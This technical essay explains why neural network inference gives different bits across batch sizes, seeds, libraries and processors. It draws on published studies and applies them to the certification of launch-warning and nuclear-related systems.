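A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units, and adding a long list one number at a time would leave nearly all of them idle. The GPU therefore splits the list into parts, adds up the parts at the same time, and combines the partial sums. How it splits the list determines how the additions are grouped.

A processor that rounds every intermediate sum to BF16 can get different totals for 1.0, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003, depending on how the additions are grouped. If one worker adds from left to right, the total is 1.0, because each 0.003 is less than half the gap between 1.0 and the next BF16 number, so every sum rounds back to 1.0. If two workers take half the list each, the first computes 1.0 + 0.003 and gets 1.0, while the second computes 0.003 + 0.003 and gets 0.006. Their combined total is 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078125.

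Both methods use a fixed order, so each gives the same bits on every run. The difference appears only when the number of workers changes. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* notes that a GPU program might use 128 threads (parallel workers) in each block, while the same calculation on an ordinary processor uses four in total. In matrix multiplication, the library often chooses the split based on the sizes of the matrices, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). The number of other inputs in a batch changes those sizes and can therefore affect a result.

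Even a short list of numbers can have many possible totals, depending on the order in which they are added. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test with eight numbers of very different sizes whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results.

Totals of more typical numbers vary much less. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of up to a million random numbers in double precision, which keeps 53 bits. For the longest lists, the reported totals changed by up to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Even a change that small can matter, because some tests of a widely used quantum simulation program allow an error of only 10⁻¹⁴.

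### Atomic additions

The order can also change between runs on the same machine. In an atomic addition, a worker adds its number to a shared total in one indivisible step, so workers cannot overwrite each other's contributions. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but the order depends on which worker finishes first. The four workers in the earlier example could add their partial sums this way.

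The problem affects CPUs as well as GPUs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran the same sum ten times on a CPU with OpenMP, a common tool for parallel programming that doesn't fix the order in which it adds partial sums. They got five different totals, which agreed to 15 digits. When they forced OpenMP to add in order, all ten totals were identical.

Whether a network has this problem depends on which operations it uses. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that running a language model normally uses no atomic additions. A GPU usually has enough separate sums to give each core its own, and where it must split a sum, most libraries combine the parts in a fixed order. Its post describes multiplying the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times and getting identical bits each time. Gond and colleagues agree that the kernels that run a language model don't use atomic additions.

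Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph neural network, which combines information from linked items, to sort scientific papers by topic. Its only source of variation was a PyTorch operation that adds numbers to a shared array. When they made training deterministic but let that operation vary during inference, about 12% of the output values differed from the deterministic result. The average difference across all outputs was roughly three parts in a million. The differences disappeared when they used a deterministic version of the operation.

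The same team ran a range of PyTorch operations 10,000 times and saw variation in only a handful. These included transposed convolutions, which image networks often use to enlarge an internal picture. An image network may therefore use atomic additions even though a language model doesn't. Checking the documentation may not settle whether it does, since the team found that PyTorch's list of deterministic operations could be wrong or incomplete.

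### Fused multiply-add

Even when the order of the additions is fixed, a processor can either multiply, round, add and round again, or use a fused multiply-add, which computes *ab* + *c* and rounds only once.

NVIDIA gives an example in decimal arithmetic with five significant digits, computing *x*² − 1 for *x* = 1.0008. With separate steps, *x*² is rounded from 1.00160064 to 1.0016, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.0016. The fused operation rounds only after the subtraction and gives 0.0016006, much closer to the exact 0.00160064. Both methods comply with IEEE 754. The processor and the way the developer compiled the code determine which method a program uses, so the same source code can give different bits even if it fixes the order of every addition.

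Some chip makers also don't fully document how their hardware orders and rounds additions. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* quotes NVIDIA's documentation as leaving the accumulation order and rounding "unspecified" for tensor cores, the GPU circuits that multiply small matrices. Boldo and colleagues observe that machine learning hardware in general is far from complying with IEEE 754, and that poor documentation makes it very difficult to prove how an algorithm will behave on it. Engineers can infer a circuit's behavior from tests, but test results are weaker evidence than a specification.

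### From a sum to the logits

A rounding difference in one layer becomes a difference in the inputs of the next. Suppose the inputs to a layer differ by at most *d*ᵢₙ between two runs. Each output is a weighted sum, so it can differ by at most

*W d*ᵢₙ + *r*

where *W* is the largest total of absolute weights leading into any one output, and *r* is the most that differences in rounding within the layer can add. Replacing negative values with zero never makes a difference larger.

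If *r* is one millionth and *W* is 2 in every layer, the logits after ten layers can differ by at most about 0.001. If *W* is 10, the limit is about 1,100, which is too large to be useful. Layers with hundreds of inputs can easily have a *W* above 10.

In practice the differences have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the logits usually change far less than this worst case. An engineer who needs a limit can either calculate one that covers every input but may be too large to use, or measure one that is realistic but covers only the inputs tested.

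### The margin condition

Let *d* be the most that any logit can move between a reference run and another run. Suppose label A has the highest logit in the reference run, *z*_A, and label B has the second highest, *z*_B. In the other run, A's logit is at least *z*_A − *d* and B's is at most *z*_B + *d*. The gap between them is then at least

(*z*_A − *d*) − (*z*_B + *d*) = (*z*_A − *z*_B) − 2*d*

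The first part, *z*_A − *z*_B, is the margin. If it exceeds 2*d*, A stays ahead of B. A also stays ahead of every other label, because those started further behind than B, so the network's choice can't change.

For example, suppose *d* is 0.01, and a classifier gives an image logits of 7.31 for "launch" and 7.25 for "glare". The margin of 0.06 is three times 2*d*, so the answer will always be "launch". For a second image the logits are 4.512 and 4.497, a margin of 0.015, which is less than 2*d*. In another run "launch" could fall to 4.502 while "glare" rises to 4.507, and the label would change. The label might also stay the same, since the two logits could move together.

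Engineers may prefer to define *d* as a bound on the distance between a computed logit and the one that exact arithmetic would give. Two runs could then err in opposite directions and differ from each other by as much as 2*d*. A margin measured in one run would therefore have to exceed 4*d* to guarantee the same label in the other.

If a network stores its logits in BF16, a change in the last bit moves a logit between 16 and 32 by 0.125. If every logit can move by one such step, only a margin above 0.25 is safe. Exact ties also become fairly common, and the program's tie-breaking rule then determines the answer.

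The condition ensures only that the choice of label stays the same. If a network sends a confidence score or an estimated position to other software, that software receives any difference in that value, however small.

### One changed token

For a language model, the condition has to hold at every token. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two runs of a model in BF16 that diverged, although both used greedy decoding. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the program picked "have".

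The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so we can calculate the gaps from these figures. "Know" led by 0.125 in the first run and was almost exactly tied in the second. The published figures for the next three tokens also fit the explanation that the logit for "know" fell by 0.125 and the gaps between the other tokens' logits did not change. For logits between 16 and 32, 0.125 is exactly one BF16 step, so a change in the last bit of one logit may have been enough to explain the difference between the runs.

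Until then, the two runs differed only by rounding errors. Afterwards, their input texts also differed. The next token follows "have" in one run and "know" in the other, so its logits may differ by whole units, far more than any *d* that rounding would explain. Each later token depends on all the text before it, so the difference stays in the input even if the two texts later share some words.

Gond and colleagues measured this on a model with eight billion weights. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again with the server handling several together, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Often hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but after it the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long for most requests. Because the comparison goes position by position, an extra word can make the text after it count as different, so the results don't measure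 how much the meaning changed.

Long outputs are particularly likely to change. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a text of 500 tokens would stay the same about 61% of the time, and a text of 10,000 tokens almost never would. More precise arithmetic makes a change less likely. Yuan and colleagues had a model write out long reasoning for 500 mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The texts diverged for more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and for 2.2% in FP32.

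An image classifier chooses one label per image, so a changed label normally affects only that image. But if a system feeds each result into the next calculation, one changed result can alter everything after it. This can happen in text generation, and in a tracker that uses the last estimated position to decide where to look next.

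## Batch size and random sampling

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on the same GPU even if every kernel adds its numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size. On a shared server, this happens mainly because the batch size changes with the number of requests in progress, which changes the order of the additions. Some programs also vary by design because they draw random numbers.

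### How other users' requests change a result

To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one user as for several. Servers therefore group requests into a batch and compute the next token for each of them at the same time. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server with ten requests in progress produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised the total to 931. Under dynamic batching, requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so the batch size changes with the load.

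The batch size affects how a kernel splits each sum among the GPU's cores, so traffic from other users can change the rounding even though none of their numbers enter the sum. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a popular serving program, calls varying batch size the largest source of nondeterminism. A kernel is batch-invariant if an input's result doesn't depend on which or how many other inputs share the batch. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant.

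Thinking Machines demonstrates this by computing the first row of a product of two large matrices in two ways. One method multiplies only the first row of one matrix by the whole of the other. The second multiplies all 2,048 rows at once and keeps the first row of the result. Each method gives the same bits every time, but the two results differ by up to 1,669. The numbers in the matrices run from −1,000 to 1,000, so the difference is less than a millionth of the combined size of the products in each sum.

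Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. It returns the same bits if it receives exactly the same requests in the same batches, but a user who sends one prompt twice doesn't control which other requests are batched with it. A verification team would have the same difficulty, because a test record that contains only the prompt and the answer omits the batching, which also affected the answer.

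### Where batch size enters the calculation

In matrix multiplication, the usual method cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes every sum in it from start to finish. Cutting a 1,024-by-1,024 output into 128-by-128 tiles gives only 64 tiles. The GPUs that Gond and colleagues used have 114 cores, so 50 would be idle. A smaller batch gives even fewer tiles. The library may then switch to split-K, in which several cores share each sum and combine their partial results. It may also switch to a different tensor-core instruction, which can add in a different order internally.

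Normalisation keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers. The common version, RMSNorm, squares the numbers for one token, averages the squares, and divides each number by the square root of that average. The kernel normally gives each token to one core. Going from 200 tokens to 2,000 doesn't change the order of the additions, because either number keeps every core busy. With only 20 tokens, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each average among several cores, which changes the order.

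Attention lets a model use the earlier text. For each new token, it computes a weighted sum over stored entries for all the tokens before it, so the sum gets longer as the text grows. A typical kernel divides this sum evenly into as many pieces as are needed to keep the GPU busy. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four pieces, each core adds 250 entries. If more requests arrive, two pieces of 500 may be enough.

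How the server divides a single request also affects the result. Many servers use prefix caching, which keeps the stored entries for a common opening, such as a standard set of instructions, and reuses them for later requests. Thinking Machines describes a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached entries separately from new ones. If the server has cached none of a 128-token text, the text fills four blocks. If it has cached the first 80 tokens, those take up three blocks (the last one half full) and the other 48 take up two, so the kernel combines five partial sums instead of four. The result therefore depends on whether someone recently sent a request with the same opening.

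Cached entries can also carry rounding differences from the batch in which the server computed them. Gond and colleagues point out that two runs can produce identical tokens while their cached entries differ, and that this difference can change a later token.

If a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs compute partial results and add them together. In the common ring method, the order of addition depends on a request's position in the batch as well as on the batch size. Gond and colleagues classify the main operations as follows:

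| Operation | Same bits at any batch size? | Same bits at any position in a batch of fixed size? |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (NVIDIA's cuBLAS library) | No | Yes |
| RMSNorm (default kernels of common serving programs) | No | Yes |
| Attention (FlashAttention-3 with splitting turned off) | Yes | Yes |
| Addition across GPUs in a ring | No | No |
| Addition across GPUs in a tree, with fixed settings | Yes | Yes |

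In mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain many alternative sets of weights, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The number of tokens that reach a given expert depends on all the requests in the batch, so the size of that expert's matrix multiplication can change even when the total batch size doesn't. If two experts' scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can also send the token through different weights, and the resulting change can be much larger than a rounding error.

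Some implementations also limit how many tokens an expert accepts, and drop or redirect the rest, so one user's tokens can displace another's. Fixing the order of the additions wouldn't solve this, because the model does a different calculation.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines measured how much the answers vary in practice. They gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights, and generated 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each with greedy decoding. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

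All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the sentence about Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 must have split again later, because no answer appeared more than 78 times.

The team then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is good evidence that the order of additions caused the variation, and that routing tokens to experts caused no variation that remained once the order was fixed. But the test used one prompt on one model, and the post doesn't give the batch sizes, so we can't infer from the 80 answers how often other prompts would vary.

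As noted earlier, the standard kernels for running a language model contain no atomic additions, which many engineers had blamed. This is stronger evidence than the replacement test, which can't rule out atomic additions alone because the new kernels would also have removed any in the old ones. If atomic additions were responsible, the results should also vary when the batch stays the same. The batch-size explanation also covers servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPUs, which He says have the same problem.

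### Variation in token probabilities

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared token probabilities, which can differ between runs even when the text is the same. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion weights (Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B) on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei processor, using BF16. They placed each of ten test questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16, filling the rest of each batch with randomly chosen questions. They ran each configuration 50 times and stopped comparing as soon as any run produced a different token.

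About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The low figure is partly due to what they measured. They recorded the ten most likely tokens at each step, and most of those had a probability close to zero. Probabilities in the middle range varied far more than those near 0 or 1. (The abstract puts this range at 0.1 to 0.9, and the conclusion at 0.2 to 0.8.)

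The logits themselves varied by similar amounts at every probability level. The difference comes from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and the first leads by a gap *g*, its probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

and a small change *δ* in the gap changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. For a change of 0.125, *p* moves by about 0.03 if it starts at 0.5, but by only about 0.001 if it starts at 0.99.

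The variation was similar across the four models and the four processors, and across versions of Gemma3 with 270 million to 12 billion weights. It grew with batch size. Fu and colleagues suggest that engineers could estimate a model's sensitivity from one run by counting the steps at which several tokens have substantial probabilities. This would help a verifier find the weak points in a test set, but it wouldn't give a bound on how far a logit can move.

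The study doesn't isolate the cause as clearly as He's experiment. The batch size stayed the same within each set of 50 runs, so most kernels should have given the same bits each time. The most likely explanation is that the accompanying questions varied in length, which changed the number of tokens in the batch. Fu and colleagues mention memory contention and differences in parallel execution as possible reasons for the growth with batch size.

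### One input at a time

An embedded network that always runs with a batch size of one doesn't have this problem. Its matrices have the same sizes every time, so a given library should split the sums the same way. Gond and colleagues say that turning off dynamic batching would make a language model server deterministic. Operators avoid this because it makes servers much slower overall. A missile's navigation computer has no other users to serve, so it loses little speed by processing one input at a time.

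But designers can reintroduce the problem without noticing. Suppose a warning system finds bright spots in a satellite image and sends them all to a classifier as one batch. The batch might contain three spots on a clear night and 40 when sunlight reflects off clouds, so the logits for a real launch could depend slightly on how many reflections are in the image. To prevent this, the designers could classify the spots one by one or pad every batch to the same size with blank images.

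A decision-support model on a shared server is exposed to the full effect of changing batch sizes. This may also interest an NSCCA team, which has to consider sabotage, because anyone who can send requests to the server can influence the batch size and so slightly affect other people's results. Forcing a particular answer this way would be difficult, since the attacker would need a near-tie and some luck with the rounding. Fu and colleagues note that an attacker might also use variations in the output to infer the server's hardware or load.

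### Temperature and the sampling step

The variation so far is accidental, but most chatbots also vary on purpose, because they draw each token at random. The program first turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (e^(*z*₁/*T*) + e^(*z*₂/*T*) + …)

where the *z*'s are the logits and *T* is a setting called the temperature. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering it to 0.5 gives 87%, 12% and 2%, and raising it to 2 gives 51%, 31% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so programs treat a temperature of zero as greedy decoding.

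*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes two ways to sample a token. The first lays the token probabilities end to end as segments of a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point, and selects the token whose segment contains it. With probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the segments end at 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 1, so a point at 0.25 selects the second token.

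The other is the Gumbel-max method, which adds random noise to every logit and takes the highest total. In the version that *DiFR* (2025) uses, the score of token *i* is

*s*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *T g*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is a random number from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution). The noise has exactly the right shape to select each token with probability *p*ᵢ.

The random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

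### When a seed restores the output

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) isolates this step with a toy program that draws tokens from the four fixed probabilities above, without an AI model. Two generators with the same seed produce the same tokens if they make the same number of draws in the same order. The same seed therefore reproduces a model's output if the probabilities, the generator's state and the sampling procedure all match.

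Real systems can meet these conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference system with a fixed seed and a fixed order of operations. Its developers ran 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and computed a checksum of the prompt, logits and tokens each time. All the checksums matched across 10,000 runs. Because the checksum covers the logits, this is stronger evidence than matching text alone. But the logits differed by about one part in ten million between an H100 and an older A100, and fixing the seed can't correct that difference.

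Two programs with the same seed can also produce different results if they lose their shared place in the random sequence. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before they draw. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that if only one token is left, some implementations, such as Ollama, select it without using a random number, while others, such as vLLM, don't have this problem. After one skipped draw, every later draw comes from a different place in the sequence. The same mismatch could occur between two copies of one program if a rounding difference put a token just below the cutoff in one copy and just above it in the other.

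Batching can also change the random numbers used in sampling. If all requests in a batch draw from one shared sequence, the numbers a request gets depend on how many others are ahead of it. Gond and colleagues use SGLang's solution, which computes the noise for each request from that request's own seed.

Even if the random numbers match exactly, a rounding difference can change which token is selected. Suppose the random point is 0.29995 in both runs, and the second segment ends at 0.30 in the first run but at 0.2999 in the next. The first run selects the second token, and the next run selects the third.

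Small changes in the logits can alter a sampled token even at steps where they can't alter the greedy choice. If one of two tokens leads by 2, a shift of 0.125 in the gap doesn't change the greedy choice. But widening the gap by that amount raises the leading token's probability at a temperature of 1 from 88.1% to 89.3%, so about one random number in 80 selects a different token. With the Gumbel-max method, the earlier margin condition applies to the scores (logits plus noise) instead of the logits, because the noise is the same in both runs.

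### Dropout left on at inference

An image classifier doesn't need to sample, but engineers may use randomness to estimate its uncertainty. Dropout is a training method that sets a random selection of the network's intermediate values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the network many times on the same image, and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty.

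Suppose a system runs the network 20 times on each image and refers the image to a person unless at least 14 runs return "launch". If an image gets "launch" in 75% of runs on average, then without a fixed seed the system will refer it to a person about 21% of the time and accept "launch" the rest of the time. Rounding normally causes far less variation than this.

Engineers can keep the method without the randomness by choosing 20 patterns of zeros in advance, storing them with the weights, and using the same 20 for every image. The certified configuration then contains 20 fixed variants of one network, and no random number generator runs in the field. The uncertainty estimate is no less accurate on average, but any peculiarity in the chosen patterns becomes permanent.

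### Is a seeded generator "random execution"?

The Department of the Air Force's manual forbids "any algorithm that uses random execution" in software that cancels a critical signal or issues a safing command. It doesn't define the phrase, so the ban may or may not cover a random number generator with a fixed seed.

The strict reading rests on the word "any". The manual makes no exception for seeds, although its drafters did write an exception for "mathematically deterministic" error correction in the rule on repairing authorization codes. The ban also covers anything that "contributes to" a non-deterministic sequence, whether or not the output changes. Seeding also creates a practical problem if a program sets its seed once at start-up and keeps drawing, because the numbers it uses for a given image then depend on everything it has processed since start-up. Verifiers could reproduce a result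 only by replaying the whole history, and they couldn't test every state the generator might be in when the operator withdraws permission.

The permissive reading depends on the word "execution". The paragraph concerns the sequence in which software runs, and the stated purpose of that part of the manual is to prevent lock-ups and unexpected shutdowns. A seeded generator is ordinary arithmetic. In a classifier with dropout, the random numbers change the data, but the processor can run the same instructions in the same order and in the same time whatever the numbers are. Such a program also fits the guidance that software should be reproducible during execution.

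The permissive reading is more convincing if the seed is part of the certified configuration, the program resets the generator before every input, and the number of draws is fixed. This reading fits language models less well, because a different token can change the length of the answer and therefore the number of steps the program runs. A generator that takes its seed from the clock or electrical noise does not qualify under either reading. A generator that keeps running from start-up without a reset is doubtful, and a cautious developer would expect the Safety Center to object.

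The question still applies in part to software outside this paragraph's scope. The rule on static memory maps excludes "run-time dependent configurations", and a seed taken from the clock looks very much like one, unlike a seed stored in the certified files.

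## Changes of processor, library and compiler

A network that processes one input at a time, with no random sampling, can still give different logits on another machine with the same weights. The chip, math library and compiler together determine how the program groups and rounds its sums, so changing any of them can change the output bits.

### What the suppliers guarantee

The companies that write neural network software guarantee identical bits only under narrow conditions. cuDNN is NVIDIA's library of ready-made kernels for its GPUs. According to the *Odds and Ends* page of the cuDNN manual, most routines in a given version produce the same bits on every run if the GPUs have the same architecture (hardware generation). NVIDIA doesn't guarantee this for any routine between different architectures.

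A few cuDNN routines can give different results even on one GPU because they use atomic additions. Toolkits use these routines mainly for training, but they also use one of them to compute transposed convolutions during inference. This may be why Shanmugavelu and colleagues saw the results of transposed convolutions vary.

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds. Intel's neural network library has a deterministic mode, partly to support "certification of some applications". The mode guarantees identical bits only on a given platform, and even the environment variables (settings stored outside the program) should stay the same.

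In *Determinism in Deep Learning*, a talk at NVIDIA's developer conference, Riach (2019) listed what had to stay fixed for bit-exact results: the number of GPUs, their architecture, how the work is distributed, and the versions of the driver, CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU programming system), cuDNN and the toolkit. The Department of the Air Force's description of a development environment omits most of these, so a program office that froze only the items in that description could install a new version of cuDNN and change the network's output.

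### Why the same weights give different bits

GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits that add a small group of products at a time to a running total, called the accumulator. Chips differ in how large the group is and how many digits the accumulator keeps.

Suppose three chips each add eight products, the first equal to 1000 and the other seven equal to 0.1. Each chip adds a group of products exactly, then rounds. Chip A adds four products at a time and keeps four significant digits. Its first group gives 1000.3, which rounds to 1000, and adding the remaining 0.4 gives 1000.4, which also rounds to 1000. Chip B adds all eight at once and rounds 1000.7 to 1001. Chip C adds four at a time but keeps six digits, so it reaches 1000.7 and rounds to 1001 only when it stores the result in four digits.

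A network labelled "FP32" may not run at full FP32 precision. In the TF32 mode of newer NVIDIA GPUs, the matrix circuits round FP32 inputs to 11 bits of precision before multiplying them. According to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, a setting in TensorRT, the company's tool for preparing trained networks to run, controls this mode. A developer who moves an "FP32" network to a GPU with TF32 should check the setting, because losing 13 of 24 bits is a far larger change than reordering additions.

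The library version matters because a library often has several kernels for one operation and selects one based on the GPU and the sizes of the matrices. NVIDIA's *cuDNN Release Notes* for version 8.3.3 list new selection rules for fusion on two GPU generations and revised rules for a third. In fusion, one kernel performs two steps together and may skip the rounding between them. An update like this could therefore change the bits of a network's output on one GPU generation but not on another.

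PyTorch has four implementations of attention and selects among them at run time. All four can give repeatable results at inference, but they add numbers in different orders, so switching between them can change the output bits. PyTorch's strict deterministic mode disables one of them. A team that turned this mode on only for testing might therefore test a different implementation from the one it deploys.

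Compilers can also regroup sums if the developer allows them to treat addition as associative (an option often called "fast math"). Many processors can add several pairs of numbers with one instruction, so the compiler keeps several partial sums and combines them at the end. The same source code then gives different groupings on a processor that handles four numbers at once and on one that handles eight. With four, the first, fifth and ninth products go into the same partial sum, while with eight, the first, ninth and seventeenth do.

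Fixing the order of additions doesn't help with functions such as the exponential, which networks use in attention and some other layers. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for addition, multiplication, division and square roots, but only recommends it for exponentials. Libraries approximate *e*ˣ, for example with the first few terms of

*e*ˣ = 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 + *x*⁴/24 + …

For *x* = 0.1, stopping the series for *e*ˣ at the *x*³ term gives 1.105167. Including the next term gives 1.105171, which is correct to seven digits. Real libraries are much more accurate than the shorter sum, but two of them can still disagree in the last bit. A simple image classifier may avoid this problem, because replacing negative values with zero needs no exponential and the label depends only on the logits.

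Splitting a model over more processors regroups its sums, as adding workers does on a single GPU. A designer might need to split the model this way if the replacement chips had less memory than the originals.

### Automatic tuning

TensorRT turns a trained network into a program for a particular GPU. Its builder times the available kernels for each layer on that GPU and keeps the fastest, according to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*. The builder saves the result as a file called an engine, which the deployed computer later loads and runs.

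If two kernels are almost equally fast, chance can determine which one the builder keeps. Suppose one takes 41.2 microseconds and the other 41.5. A brief dip in the GPU's clock speed during a build could make the first look slower. The two kernels typically add numbers in different orders, so NVIDIA warns that separate builds typically don't give bit-identical results. If a network had ten such near-ties and the builder had a one-in-ten chance of picking the slower kernel each time, two builds would make the same ten choices only about 14% of the time.

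The differences could once be larger. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*, from an earlier edition of the documentation, says that the competing kernels could run at different precisions. Since version 11, developers have had to specify the precision throughout the network, and TensorRT keeps to it.

A finished engine is deterministic in a fixed environment, with a few exceptions, including layers that draw random numbers and layers that write several values to the same location. The batch effects described earlier also apply.

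In nuclear certification, the verifiers' bit-for-bit comparison assumes that an honest rebuild will match the developer's file, but two honest builds of an engine can differ. A mismatch would then no longer be a sign of tampering, and a saboteur could hide a change among the innocent differences. The verifiers also couldn't treat the engine as mere data, because NVIDIA equates loading an untrusted engine with running untrusted native code. The Department of the Air Force says that verifiers should be able to read and audit automatically generated source code easily, but an engine contains compiled kernels.

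Developers can remove chance from kernel selection with TensorRT's editable timing cache. During the first build, they save a log and a cache file that record the kernel for each layer, then use the cache to assign the same kernels in later builds. The cache then belongs in the certified configuration with the weights. NVIDIA describes this only as a way to get the same kernels, so verifiers would still have to check that the finished files match.

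PyTorch can instead tune while the program is running. When its optional benchmarking feature is on and a convolution (a layer that slides a small filter across an image) first receives an input of a new size, cuDNN times several algorithms. The program then uses the fastest for that size until it exits. PyTorch's documentation warns that a later run may select a different algorithm, even on the same machine. A tester who repeated an image a million times without restarting the program would never see this change. The developer can turn the feature off, though this may slow the program.

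### The same model in 12 configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how such changes affect a model's answers. They tested two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, and two ordinary chat models, all with seven or eight billion weights. The tests were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and three sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

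Each model ran in 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The team used greedy decoding and ran all 12 configurations in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
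|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When scores have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest are further apart than that. In the six A100 configurations, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME'24 problems in BF16 and 13 every time in FP32. It averaged 13.7 in BF16, so BF16 made the model less predictable but not worse on average. The variation in percentage scores is large partly because the test is small and each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's spread was about one point.

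FP32 left small differences in accuracy on other tests. The largest spread was 0.78 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the medium LiveCodeBench problems. Accuracy doesn't capture many differences, because different texts can reach the same answer. The same model's FP32 text differed between configurations for 30% of the hard LiveCodeBench problems. The earlier figure of 2.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 may be too low, since the paper's appendix gives 5.8% for the same model, test and format.

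The experiment is strong evidence that precision matters but much weaker evidence about the effect of changing the processor, because accuracy varied widely even when the GPU type stayed the same. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of the Qwen-based reasoning model's accuracy was 11.81 points across the six L40S configurations. It was 13.47 points on four L40S GPUs when only the batch size changed.

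Token probabilities give a clearer comparison than accuracy because they show small shifts even when no token changes. They varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. Going from two GPUs to four generally increased the variation on the L40S but often decreased it on the A100. Yuan and colleagues suggest reasons, such as differences in how the chips implement arithmetic, but didn't test them separately.

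The design also leaves out several changes that matter for a weapon. Both GPUs come from one manufacturer, all the models ran on one serving program (vLLM), and the 12 configurations don't vary the library version or the compiler. Yuan and colleagues caution that much larger models, other accelerators and other kinds of network might behave differently.

Fu and colleagues measured the variation within each of the NVIDIA and Huawei processors they tested, so their results don't show whether Huawei's Ascend 910 and an A100 would produce the same results. *EigenAI* tests a processor change more directly by comparing an H100 with an A100, and it found small differences in the logits.

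### Image classifiers on different devices

Image classifiers show the same problem. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofmann and Böhme (2023) ran image networks with fixed weights and inputs on 75 platforms. The results differed between platforms, and sometimes between runs on the same platform. On CPUs, they traced most differences to instructions that process several numbers at once. On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm at run time.

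Convolution algorithms can differ in more than the order of additions. Suppose a filter has three weights, *g*₀, *g*₁ and *g*₂, and the inputs are *d*₀, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. The direct method computes the first output as

*d*₀*g*₀ + *d*₁*g*₁ + *d*₂*g*₂

Winograd's method computes the same output as

(*d*₀ − *d*₂)*g*₀ + (*d*₁ + *d*₂)(*g*₀ + *g*₁ + *g*₂)/2 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)(*g*₀ − *g*₁ + *g*₂)/2

Multiplying out the brackets shows that the two are equal in exact arithmetic. Winograd's method reuses two of its products for the next output, so it computes two outputs with four multiplications instead of six. It also rounds different intermediate numbers, so forcing both programs to add from left to right wouldn't make their results match.

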